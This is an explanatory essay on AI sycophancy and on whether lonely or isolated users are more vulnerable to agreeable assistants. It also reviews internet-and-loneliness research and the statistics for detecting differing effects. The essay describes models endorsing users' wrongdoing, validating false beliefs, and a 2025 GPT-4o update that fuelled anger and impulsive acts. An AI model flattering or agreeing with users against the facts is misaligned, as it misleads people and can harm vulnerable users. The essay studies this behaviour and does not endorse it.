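# Which users are most vulnerable to agreeable AI assistants, and should safeguards differ between users?

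## What is an agreeable assistant, and what does it mean to be vulnerable to one?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. About half of American adults now use an AI assistant. Most want information or help with work, but some also bring their quarrels, worries and low moods, and a smaller number treat the assistant as a friend or partner. Assistants tend to side with the user, often more than a human adviser would. Researchers call this sycophancy.

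Much of the concern about agreeable assistants centers on lonely and isolated people, who may have nobody to contradict the chatbot. If these assistants harm them more than other users, there is a case for giving them extra protections. That case depends partly on what "vulnerable" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Confirming a correct sum, for example, is not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reply as sycophantic if it meets three conditions: the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply shifts toward it; and the shift reduces accuracy or weakens judgment, such as by omitting a correction or leaving a premise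 unexamined.

The simplest case is agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model is sycophantic if it repeats the 5 when it would otherwise answer 6, but not if it gives a wrong answer because it cannot subtract. Cases like this are easy to measure because they have a right answer.

Personal conversations seldom have a correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, therefore used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One writer had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. Human commenters blamed the writer, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the intention to clean up commendable. On 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the writer, eight models said the writer was not at fault 42% of the time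 on average. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports a later study led by Cheng, in which the figure for 11 models was 51%. Forum verdicts are a rough standard of right and wrong, but they do show that models endorsing the user's conduct in about half of such cases differ greatly from what strangers think.

An assistant can also mislead without endorsing anything, by accepting how a user frames a question. Cheng and colleagues cite a longboarder who, after some bad falls and a near miss with a car, wanted to become more fearless. A human replied that the fear was normal and even useful, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. Across similar open-ended questions, models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies and humans in 60%. Only part of the 90% can be sycophancy, because most questions rest on reasonable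 premises, as the human figure suggests, and accepting those is just part of answering the question.

Researchers differ on whether warmth alone counts as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also count emotional validation as a form of social sycophancy, and found it in 76% of the models' replies and 22% of the humans'. Li and colleagues count politeness, warmth or appropriate empathy only when accuracy or judgment suffers. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes broad agreement that substantive deference is undesirable, whereas the merits of social deference depend on context. The narrower definition seems better for questions about harm, because a lonely person could benefit from a reply's kindness but be harmed by its bad advice.

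Experimenters can separate warmth from agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared assistants that had identical instructions on tone and differed only in how they responded to participants' views. In ordinary development, though, warmth and agreement tend to occur together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions were wrong about 7 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief. Retraining two of the models to sound colder caused little or no loss of accuracy. So a developer who makes an assistant warmer may also make it more agreeable, although warmth is not itself the problem.

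### Why training on approval produces it

Developers commonly tune an assistant with human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant toward replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the second model learns to score agreement highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this tendency in existing data, where a reply was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views.

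*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which tuning increases sycophancy. When tuning is weak, the rate of agreement with a user's false belief changes by roughly β × Cov(A, r). Here β is the strength of the tuning, A is 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not, r is the reply's score, and the covariance is taken over the model's replies before tuning. Sycophancy therefore grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, but it barely changes if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before tuning.

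The best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure partly to a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

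Approval probably explains only part of assistants' agreeableness. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that the more agreeable reply won more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Heavy tuning can amplify even a small preference for agreement, but other factors add to it. When the researchers put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points across 14 models, which is relevant to any product that remembers its users.

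### General assistants and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are built for this. ChatGPT is a general assistant that most people use for tasks and information (instrumental use), but it becomes a companion for someone who confides in it every night. In *AI Companions*, Linthicum (2026) treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

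Even people on companion apps do not always describe their use consistently. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that only 11.8% of the users it studied chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own terms.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots. Ten percent of all adults (very roughly 27 million people) use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% (very roughly 11 million) use them for companionship. One in five adults under 30 uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Forty-four percent of adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI.

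Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because their questions are broader. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classifies 27% of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users". But its definition includes people who use AI for amusement, and 66% of the group had used it to entertain themselves. Only 20% of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 35% said they had used a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users, though some were probably thinking of ChatGPT. Pew's numbers look the most reliable for regular use in the United States.

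British figures show a similar gap between occasional and regular use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults. A third had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

In the surveys, most personal support comes from general assistants. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Among the British adults who had sought company or support from AI, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% a product designed for companionship. A safeguard that applied only to companion apps would therefore miss most of the people it was meant for. In the Elon group, 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

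### Loneliness and social isolation

Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection, while social isolation means having few contacts or close ties. Someone can be lonely without being isolated, or the reverse, so a study of one condition is not automatically evidence about the other.

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a 20-item questionnaire that also has a three-item version for surveys. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used the short version, which asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. The scale measures a feeling, even in the item about isolation.

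To measure isolation, researchers often use the Lubben Social Network Scale, which was designed for older adults. In the six-item version, people report how many relatives, and then how many friends, they hear from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Scores range from 0 to 30, and people who score below 12 are conventionally considered at risk of isolation.

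Chatbots make the choice of scale more important. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may stop feeling a lack of companionship, and their UCLA score will improve even if they have met no one new. Their Lubben score should stay the same, or get worse if the chatbot replaces time with friends. (It could also improve, because 31% of the Elon group consider their chatbot a friend and some might count it as one on the questionnaire.) A trial that measures only loneliness can therefore show a benefit while participants become more isolated.

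### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

When people call isolated users vulnerable, they may mean baseline risk (how likely a person is to have a bad outcome without the assistant), exposure (how much the person uses it, and for what purpose), or susceptibility (how much the same exposure changes that person's outcome). All three could apply to one person, but none implies the others.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 isolated users and 1,000 well-connected users use the same assistant equally, for the same things. The table gives the number of people in distress in each group, with three possible outcomes for the isolated users.

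| Group | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected users | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Isolated users, equally susceptible | 300 | 320 | +20 |
| Isolated users, more susceptible | 300 | 360 | +60 |
| Isolated users, who benefit | 300 | 280 | −20 |

Suppose the true figures are 320 and 120. Anyone who surveys users will find far more distress among the isolated and may well blame the assistant for the gap. But the gap was 200 people before anyone opened the app, and it is 200 people afterwards. The assistant adds 20 cases in each group. (As a proportion of where each group started, the rise is actually steeper among the well-connected, at 20% against about 7%. The comparison here is in numbers of people.)

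If the figure for isolated users were 360 instead of 320, they would be more susceptible, because the same use would do three times as much damage. If it were 280, the assistant would be helping them, but a survey would still find them much worse off than other users, at 280 against 120. The finding that lonely or isolated chatbot users are doing badly is therefore consistent with all three cases and doesn't show which one is true.

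The assumption of equal use also matters. If isolated people spent three times as many hours with the assistant as others did, and each hour did the same harm to anyone, they would also have 60 extra cases. The cause would then be exposure, and an isolated person who used the assistant no more than others would be at no special risk from it.

Each kind of vulnerability calls for a different response. High baseline risk is a reason to help the person, with treatment, company or whatever else they lack. In the 320 case, taking the assistant away would spare 20 isolated people and leave 300 in distress. If the true figure is 280, taking it away would put 20 more in distress. High exposure is a reason to limit use, provided that harm grows with use. High susceptibility is a reason to change the assistant, for instance so that it agrees less readily with the people whom agreement hurts most.

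## Did the internet help or harm isolated people?

Similar worries about lonely people and the internet preceded those about chatbots, and there is far more data on the internet's effects. From the mid-1990s, researchers tried to work out whether going online left isolated people better or worse off. They had the same difficulty separating baseline risk, exposure and susceptibility.

### The Internet Paradox studies

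In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, and recorded how much they used it. Family members answered questionnaires before going online and again one to two years later. *Internet paradox* (1998) gives the results for 169 people in 73 households. Among those who used the internet more, communication within the family declined, social circles shrank, and loneliness and depression rose. The researchers called this a paradox because the families used the internet mostly to communicate, which normally does people good.

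Some early evidence that the internet makes people lonely came from a study in which every family got internet access, so the researchers could only compare heavy users with light ones. People whose lives were going badly for other reasons might have spent more time online. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, describe the families as having stronger social ties than the population as a whole, and note that few of their friends and relatives had internet access at the time. Going online may therefore have disrupted relationships that were working well. The researchers accept that a more socially deprived group might have benefited.

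The harm also faded. When Kraut's team surveyed 208 of the family members until February 1998, they found that loneliness had risen with internet use in the first 12 to 18 months but had no link with it afterwards. Depressive symptoms rose with use in the first period and fell with it in the second. Of the original findings, only the increase in stress persisted. People may have learned to use the internet better, or it may have become more useful, because the number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998 and many more friends and relatives were online. The study followed one group through both changes, so it cannot separate their effects.

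*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) added a second study, of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Kraut's team planned it as a randomized experiment, offering half of the computer-buying households free internet service and giving the other half $225. But within six months, 84% of the households given money had internet access anyway, compared with 94% of those offered free service. The researchers had to pool the two groups and go back to comparing people who used the internet more with people who used it less.

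This time the average results were mostly good. Over the year, people who used the internet more had larger gains in the size of their social circles, their face-to-face contact with friends and family, and their trust in others. Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, had fewer negative feelings and gained self-esteem, but Kiesler and colleagues report the opposite pattern for introverts.

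According to the published summary, the same is true of people with little social support, but the evidence for this is weaker. Support made a statistically significant difference to only two outcomes, family communication and computer skill, and not to loneliness or depression. The result therefore mostly concerns introverts, who aren't necessarily isolated, since they can have a close family and several good friends.

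Differences in what people did online did not explain the results either. People with less support were slightly more likely to visit chat rooms and meet strangers, but accounting for such differences did not significantly change the estimates. People may instead have differed in how susceptible they were, though the researchers had only rough, self-reported measures of internet use.

### Who gains, and how

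Kraut's team tested two opposing hypotheses. According to the rich-get-richer hypothesis, sociable and well-supported people gain most from the internet, because they have friends to keep up with and the social skills to make more. According to the social compensation hypothesis, people who are introverted or lack support gain most, because they can find company and advice online that they cannot find nearby. Well-connected people, meanwhile, may swap strong ties for weaker ones. Kiesler and colleagues compare this to a finding that peer support groups could harm cancer patients who already had an emotionally supportive spouse.

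Both hypotheses concern relative gains. Even if the rich-get-richer hypothesis were true, isolated people could still benefit from the internet, only less than others. But introverts appeared to lose in absolute terms.

The displacement hypothesis holds that time online replaces time with other people and so increases loneliness. The stimulation hypothesis holds that online contact strengthens existing friendships and helps people form new ones. *Loneliness and Social Internet Use* (Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo, 2018) describes a 2007 study by Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter that compared the two directly in a large sample of adolescents. The adolescents mainly used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, and the quality of those friendships accounted for the link between online contact and well-being. This supports the stimulation hypothesis, but only for people with friends to message.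 A later study of people aged 18 to 63 found that those with larger online networks did not have larger offline ones.

Someone who sees nobody has no time with friends for the internet to displace, so displacement may not hurt isolated people most. They can still lose the chance to make friends, and that loss may take years to show up. The effect of displacement also depends on which activity the internet replaces. In Kraut's second study, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as people got online.

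### Evidence on both sides

Some studies found that online contact helped. For *In Defense of the Internet* (2002), Shaw and Gant paired up 40 psychology students for five anonymous online chats over about four to eight weeks, on light topics such as which car they would buy or whether they read their horoscope. Loneliness and depression fell, while self-esteem and perceived support rose. But every student took part in the chats, so there was no comparison group, and the changes may have had other causes, such as the students' three in-person meetings with the experimenter or their settling into the semester. The experiment is weak evidence that chatting helps, and weaker evidence for social compensation, because the researchers did not specifically recruit lonely students.

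Rains and Tsetsi (2016), in *Social support and digital inequality*, tested compensation more directly with a 2010 telephone survey of 2,255 American adults. Among people who did not use the internet, those who knew more people felt they had more support available. A network one standard deviation larger went with roughly 0.23 standard deviations more support. Among internet users who did not regularly use social network sites, the figure was only 0.06. For practical support, such as having someone to help if you were confined to bed, the figures were 0.32 and 0.05. Having a small network seemed to matter less for people who were online.

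This fits social compensation, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that the internet caused the difference. People with few contacts who had got online by 2010 may have been healthier or more confident than those who had not. Network size is also a poor measure of isolation, since it counts everyone a person knows, an average of 643 people. The number of people with whom someone discusses important matters is a better measure, and on it the survey found no significant difference of this kind between internet users and non-users. It did find one in emotional support between regular users of Facebook or MySpace and other internet users.

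Results from social networks lean the other way. In *Do the Socially Rich Get Richer?*, Cecilia Cheng, Hsin-yi Wang and colleagues (2019) pooled 178 samples with 108,068 people. They measured how much people used social networks separately from what they gained from them, which earlier researchers had often treated as the same question. Extraverts used social networks more and reported more "online social capital", meaning help and other resources from online contacts. Socially anxious adults also used them more but didn't report more of these resources, and lonely people reported fewer.

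This shows that seeking compensation online is different from getting it. It does not quite show that the rich get richer, because the studies measured how much support people had, not how much they had gained. People with few friends bring few friends to Facebook, so even if the site helped lonely people as much as everyone else, they would still report less support from it. Surveys of chatbot users have a similar problem, because high baseline risk can look like harm caused by the chatbot.

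### Using the internet to reach people or avoid them

Nowland and colleagues argue that how people use the internet explains much of the conflict in the research. In their account, it reduces loneliness when people use it as a "way-station" to new or closer relationships and increases loneliness when they use it to escape the strain of social life. One study they cite found that people who used Facebook to make new friends became less lonely over time, while those who used it to make up for poor social skills became lonelier.

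Nowland and colleagues also argue that loneliness pushes people toward the less helpful kind of use. Lonely people tend to prefer communicating online, where they feel more in control and more able to be themselves. They are more likely to watch others without joining in, and to keep friendships online that could have moved offline. The researchers argue that online relationships mostly help when they eventually lead to meeting in person.

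If Nowland and colleagues are right, lonely people are vulnerable largely because of how they use the internet, which is a form of exposure. An isolated person who used it to arrange a weekly card game could do as well as anyone. The researchers therefore recommend helping lonely people use the internet differently.

Several programs that taught older people to use email or video calls reduced their loneliness, and in some studies the improvement lasted up to 36 months, long after contact with the trainers had ended. Nowland and colleagues suggest that loneliness in old age has more to do with actual isolation, which a video call with family can relieve. By contrast, a student surrounded by people may be lonely for reasons that more contact does not address.

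Their account is plausible but hard to test, because most of the studies behind it measured loneliness and internet use only once. Studies that followed people over time are also hard to interpret, since people who go on Facebook because they struggle socially are already at higher risk of becoming lonelier, whether or not they use it. Their motives for going online may therefore predict later loneliness even if the internet has little effect on it.

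### Paying people to leave social media

Randomized trials avoid this problem. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a randomly chosen group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being improved. They spent more time socializing with family and friends, which supports the idea that Facebook displaces time with other people, but they also spent more time watching television alone.

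*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Both groups then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move the median user to about the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

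Some groups seemed to benefit more than others. The Facebook effect was larger for people aged 35 and over. The Instagram effect was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the groups differed was borderline.

In the 2018 trial, leaving Facebook helped people more if they were already unhappy. In the 2020 trial, which had about 20 times as many people as any earlier experiment, the researchers found no significant difference between people who started with better and worse moods. Heavier users also didn't benefit significantly more than lighter ones. On this evidence, unhappiness is a poor way to identify the people social media harms most.

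Loneliness may be different, and the researchers did not list it among the traits they used to compare users. A small average effect could hide a large one in a small group. If a tenth of users were very lonely, and leaving Facebook improved their mood by 0.6 standard deviations while doing nothing for anyone else, the average improvement would be only 0.06 standard deviations. The trial also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week. Someone whose whole social life was on Facebook would probably have wanted more money, so the trial may have missed the isolated people who got the most from Facebook.

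The trial measured the effect of swapping one app for others more than the effect of going offline. Phone records from some participants showed that leaving Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only about nine. People who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before.

The researchers also used their data to check how well standard non-experimental methods would have done. Those methods gave answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions, which is a reason to doubt much of the earlier literature, including the studies for and against social compensation, which mostly relied on such methods.

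### One estimate per person

Comparing groups can miss differences within them, since two introverts of the same age may react to social media in opposite ways. Valkenburg and her colleagues later tried to estimate effects for individual adolescents by asking each one several times a day about their social media use and how they felt, then examining how the two varied together. For self-esteem, they found little or no effect in most adolescents, though small minorities seemed to do better or worse.

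If those minorities are real, broad labels such as "lonely" or "introverted" may be too crude to guide protection. But the method is better at showing that people's patterns vary than at identifying who needs protection. Each estimate rests on a limited number of answers from one person, so some adolescents will appear to be harmed or helped by chance alone. Daily fluctuations also do not establish cause. A teenager who feels worse after an hour on Instagram may have opened it because of an argument with a friend.

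### What carries over to chatbots

The main difference between the internet and chatbots is that the internet connected people to other people. Isolated users could find a support group for a rare illness, a friend in another city or a spouse. A chatbot can relieve the feeling of loneliness, but a relationship with it can never move offline, the step Nowland and colleagues think matters most. With chatbots, social compensation therefore seems more plausible for loneliness than for social isolation.

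A chatbot could still help someone build ties indirectly. It could suggest a local club, help draft a message to an estranged sister or let a nervous person rehearse a difficult conversation. This would be a form of stimulation, but it depends on the user then contacting someone. Chatting with it for company every evening would not encourage the user to do that, and could reduce their motivation to look for people.

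The usual reasons for expecting sociable people to benefit most apply less well to chatbots. Extraverts could gain more from the internet because they had friends to write to and found it easy to make new ones. Talking to a chatbot doesn't require friends or ease in making them. But well-connected users have a different advantage, since they can ask a friend whether the chatbot's advice makes sense.

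The internet's early harm may have faded because friends and relatives came online. A chatbot does not become better company when a user's friends and relatives start using one too. People may learn to use chatbots more wisely, and developers may improve them, but the recovery in Kraut's first sample gives little reason to expect that any harm from chatbots will pass.

The attraction of control is probably the finding that applies most strongly to chatbots. If lonely people prefer online conversation because it feels safer, a chatbot should appeal to them even more, because it is always available and keeps replying for as long as they want to talk. It also spares them some dangers, as lonely people are more likely than others to be bullied online. But people in a chat room could disagree with a user, misunderstand them or get tired of hearing about the same grievance. Those exchanges were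 sometimes unpleasant, but they also exposed users to other views. The internet studies compared more contact with less, and did not test what happens when the other party nearly always agrees.

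## How can a study show that an effect differs between people?

The internet studies often found that isolated people were doing badly, but few could show that going online had affected them differently from other people. Research on chatbots faces the same problem. A randomized trial of ordinary size can show that an assistant changes people on average. Researchers usually need a much larger trial to show that it changes isolated people more, and they have to be careful about what they compare.

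### Average and conditional effects

Suppose a woman would score 50 on a loneliness questionnaire after a month with an assistant and 45 after the same month without it. Statisticians call these scores her potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The assistant's effect on her is the difference, 5 points. Nobody can measure this effect, because she either has the assistant that month or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two scores.

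They can still estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average over a population. If they give the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the participants, the two halves will be alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to record. The difference between the two mean scores is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect. (This assumes that one participant's assistant does not affect another participant. The assumption could fail if two friends took part and one began confiding in a chatbot instead of in the other.)

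An average can hide opposite effects. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, give the example of admitting suicidal patients to hospital. Many studies detected no average effect on later suicidal behavior, but a subsequent study identified some patients whom admission seemed to help and others whom it seemed to harm.

Researchers look for such differences by estimating the conditional average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. This is the average effect among people whose traits X have the values x, such as being 30 years old, living alone and scoring 50 for loneliness. If the effect varies with a trait, that trait is called a moderator. Researchers need to measure moderators before the trial starts, because a month with an assistant could change how lonely someone is. The conditional effect is still an average, so the assistant could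 help one lonely 30-year-old and harm another with the same measured traits.

### Why a risk factor need not be a moderator

A trait can raise a person's baseline risk without making them more susceptible to the treatment. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) therefore use people's traits to separately predict the outcome without the treatment and the treatment's effect.

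A moderator found in a trial may not be the cause of the difference either. Suppose an assistant harms lonely participants more than others. The researchers randomized access to the assistant but not loneliness, and lonely participants may also sleep worse or be out of work more often. Poor sleep, rather than loneliness, might make them more susceptible. Loneliness would still help identify who needs protection, at least in similar populations, but making people less lonely might not make them less susceptible.

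Participants also usually decide how much to use the assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomized trial of 981 people, recorded how long they spent with a chatbot each day. If lonely people in such a trial used the chatbot for longer, a larger effect on them could be due to the extra time and not to greater susceptibility. Comparing only people with equal hours would not solve this, because people who choose long hours differ from others in ways that the random assignment did not balance.

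*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes randomizing something closer to what is being studied, such as a single message within a conversation. To study sycophancy, researchers could let a conversation run to a certain point and then randomly choose whether the assistant agrees with the user or challenges them. If this choice affected lonely users more than others, that would be much better evidence that they are more susceptible. But the result would apply only to conversations that reached such a point, and the same reply can mean different things after different conversations.

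### Reading an interaction term

The standard way to test for a moderator is a regression with an interaction term:

Y = a + bT + cG + dTG + error

Here T is 1 for people given the assistant and 0 for the rest, and G is 1 for isolated people and 0 for well-connected ones. Suppose that distress rises from 10% to 12% among well-connected users and from 30% to 36% among isolated users, as in one of the invented cases above. Then, in percentage points:

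- a = 10, the level of distress among well-connected people without the assistant.
- b = 2, the effect of the assistant on well-connected people.
- c = 20, the gap between the groups without the assistant, which reflects baseline risk.
- d = 4, the amount by which the effect on isolated people exceeds the effect on well-connected people.

Only d shows whether isolation is a moderator.

Readers can easily mistake b for the average effect, which is 4 points, twice as large as b, if half the participants are isolated. To make b the average effect, researchers can code T and G as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) recommends in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. This changes what b and c mean but leaves d the same.

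### Points, ratios and odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. In the earlier example of equal susceptibility, distress rose from 10% to 12% among well-connected users and from 30% to 32% among isolated users. In percentage points, d is zero, but the proportional rise was larger among well-connected users. A researcher could therefore correctly report that the groups are equally susceptible, using percentage points, or that well-connected users are more susceptible, using ratios.

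The group with the larger effect on one scale can have the smaller effect on the other. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use logistic regression, which works with odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). If an assistant raises the rate of distress from 30% to 34% among isolated users and from 10% to 12% among well-connected users, it adds twice as many cases per hundred people in the isolated group. But the odds of distress rise by about 20% among isolated users and 23% among well-connected users, so the interaction term for isolation in a logistic regression is negative. Uri Simonsohn warned of this problem in a 2017 post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods.

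For decisions about safeguards, percentage points are usually the better scale, because they give the number of people harmed. A trial that measures loneliness with a questionnaire could understate the harm to the loneliest users, because someone who already gives the loneliest possible answer to every question cannot score any higher.

### How many people a trial needs

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new participants. Suppose N people take part, half of them use the assistant, and outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The mean outcome of n people has a variance of σ²/n. The estimated average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its variance is 2 × σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, and its standard error is 2σ/√N.

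Now suppose half the people in each arm are isolated. The interaction is the effect on isolated people minus the effect on the others, so it combines four means of N/4 people each. Its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large as before.

If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the average effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

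With 340 people per arm, the standard errors are about 0.077 standard deviations for the average effect and 0.153 for the interaction. The table shows three ways an average effect of 0.20 could split between isolated users and others, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Effect on isolated users | Effect on others | Difference | Chance of detecting the difference with 680 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
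|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 10% | about 12,500 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 26% | about 3,100 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 74% | about 780 |

Even if the assistant affected only isolated users, the trial would miss the difference about one time in four. If it affected them somewhat more than others, the trial would nearly always miss the difference. Gelman treats a moderate difference like the one in the top row as a reasonable default, since most treatments that work do so fairly consistently. Some differences are much larger, and the theory that agreement harms only people who have nobody to contradict the assistant predicts roughly the difference in the bottom row. A trial of this size could test that theory reasonably well, but not the weaker claim that isolated people are somewhat more susceptible.

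These figures assume that half the participants are isolated. If only a tenth were, the standard error of the interaction would rise to about 0.26, and the effects would have to differ by about 0.72 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detection. Researchers studying very lonely users therefore need to recruit them deliberately. A short questionnaire will also put some lonely people in the wrong group, which makes the measured difference in effects smaller and harder to detect.

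Small trials also exaggerate the differences they detect. If the true difference is 0.10, an estimate has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, and the significant estimates would average about 0.37. A large difference found in a single small trial is therefore probably smaller than it looks, if it is real.

Another common error is to test each group separately instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose the trial of 680 people finds an effect of 0.25 in isolated users, which is statistically significant, and 0.15 in others, which is not. The difference is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.153, which could easily be chance, so these results don't show that the assistant affects only isolated users. Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many small studies seem to find interactions.

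### Testing many traits

According to the blog, the most likely reason is that researchers test one trait after another until they get a significant result. If a trial tests 20 unrelated traits and none of them matters, the chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level is about 64%. Subgroup analyses are common. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that 76 of 189 randomized trials in leading economics journals reported effects for at least one subgroup.

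One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a list of the traits to be tested before they see the results. Readers can then tell a planned comparison from one that somebody noticed afterwards. Another is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real differences harder to find. With 20 tests, the chance of detecting the difference in the bottom row of the table falls from 74% to about 34%. Preregistering two or three traits with a good argument behind them is better, and loneliness would surely be one of them.

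*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why studies should correct for the number of traits they test. In two experiments, people used a language model to help them write stories about their own lives, meant to make a distant policy risk feel closer. The first experiment compared this with using the tool to write about something unrelated, and the effect was smaller for people with greater "personal distress" (p = .018). The second compared it with reading a story by an expert, and the effect was larger for those people (p = .012). Either result alone might have seemed a plausible finding about vulnerable users, but neither remained significant after correction.

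### Causal forests

Preregistration has a cost, because it discourages researchers from looking for differences they didn't expect. Perhaps an assistant harms only young people who live alone and sleep badly, a combination nobody would think to list in advance. Causal forests, which Wager and Athey (2015) developed in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, search for such combinations automatically. The main version works as follows:

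1. Draw a random subsample of the participants and divide it in half.
2. In one half, try different traits and cut-off points, such as an age of 25, and choose the split that makes the estimated effects on either side differ most.
3. Split each side again in the same way until the groups, called leaves, are small. The result is a tree.
4. Sort the other half of the subsample into these leaves. In each leaf, subtract the mean outcome of people without the assistant from the mean outcome of people with it.
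5. Repeat this with a thousand or more new subsamples. To estimate the effect for someone with given traits, average the estimates from the leaves they fall into.

Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it never uses the same person's outcome both to choose the splits and to estimate the effects. Without this rule, the algorithm would pick splits where chance had made the effects look different, and then report those chance differences as findings. One half of the sample can be used to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. The halves change from tree to tree, so the forest still uses everyone's data. Sverdrup and colleagues describe a later version that also starts by subtracting from each person's outcome the value predicted from their traits, so that baseline risk is less likely to be mistaken for an effect.

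With enough data, and under certain conditions, the estimates center on the true conditional effects and have valid confidence intervals, but a thousand people may not be enough. In Wager and Athey's simulations with 1,000 people and eight traits, two of which mattered, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 86% of the time at the best setting they tried, and far less often at others. The typical error was about 0.3 standard deviations. That is tolerable for the simulated effects, which ranged from 1 to 4 standard deviations, but it would hide differences around an average effect of 0.20.

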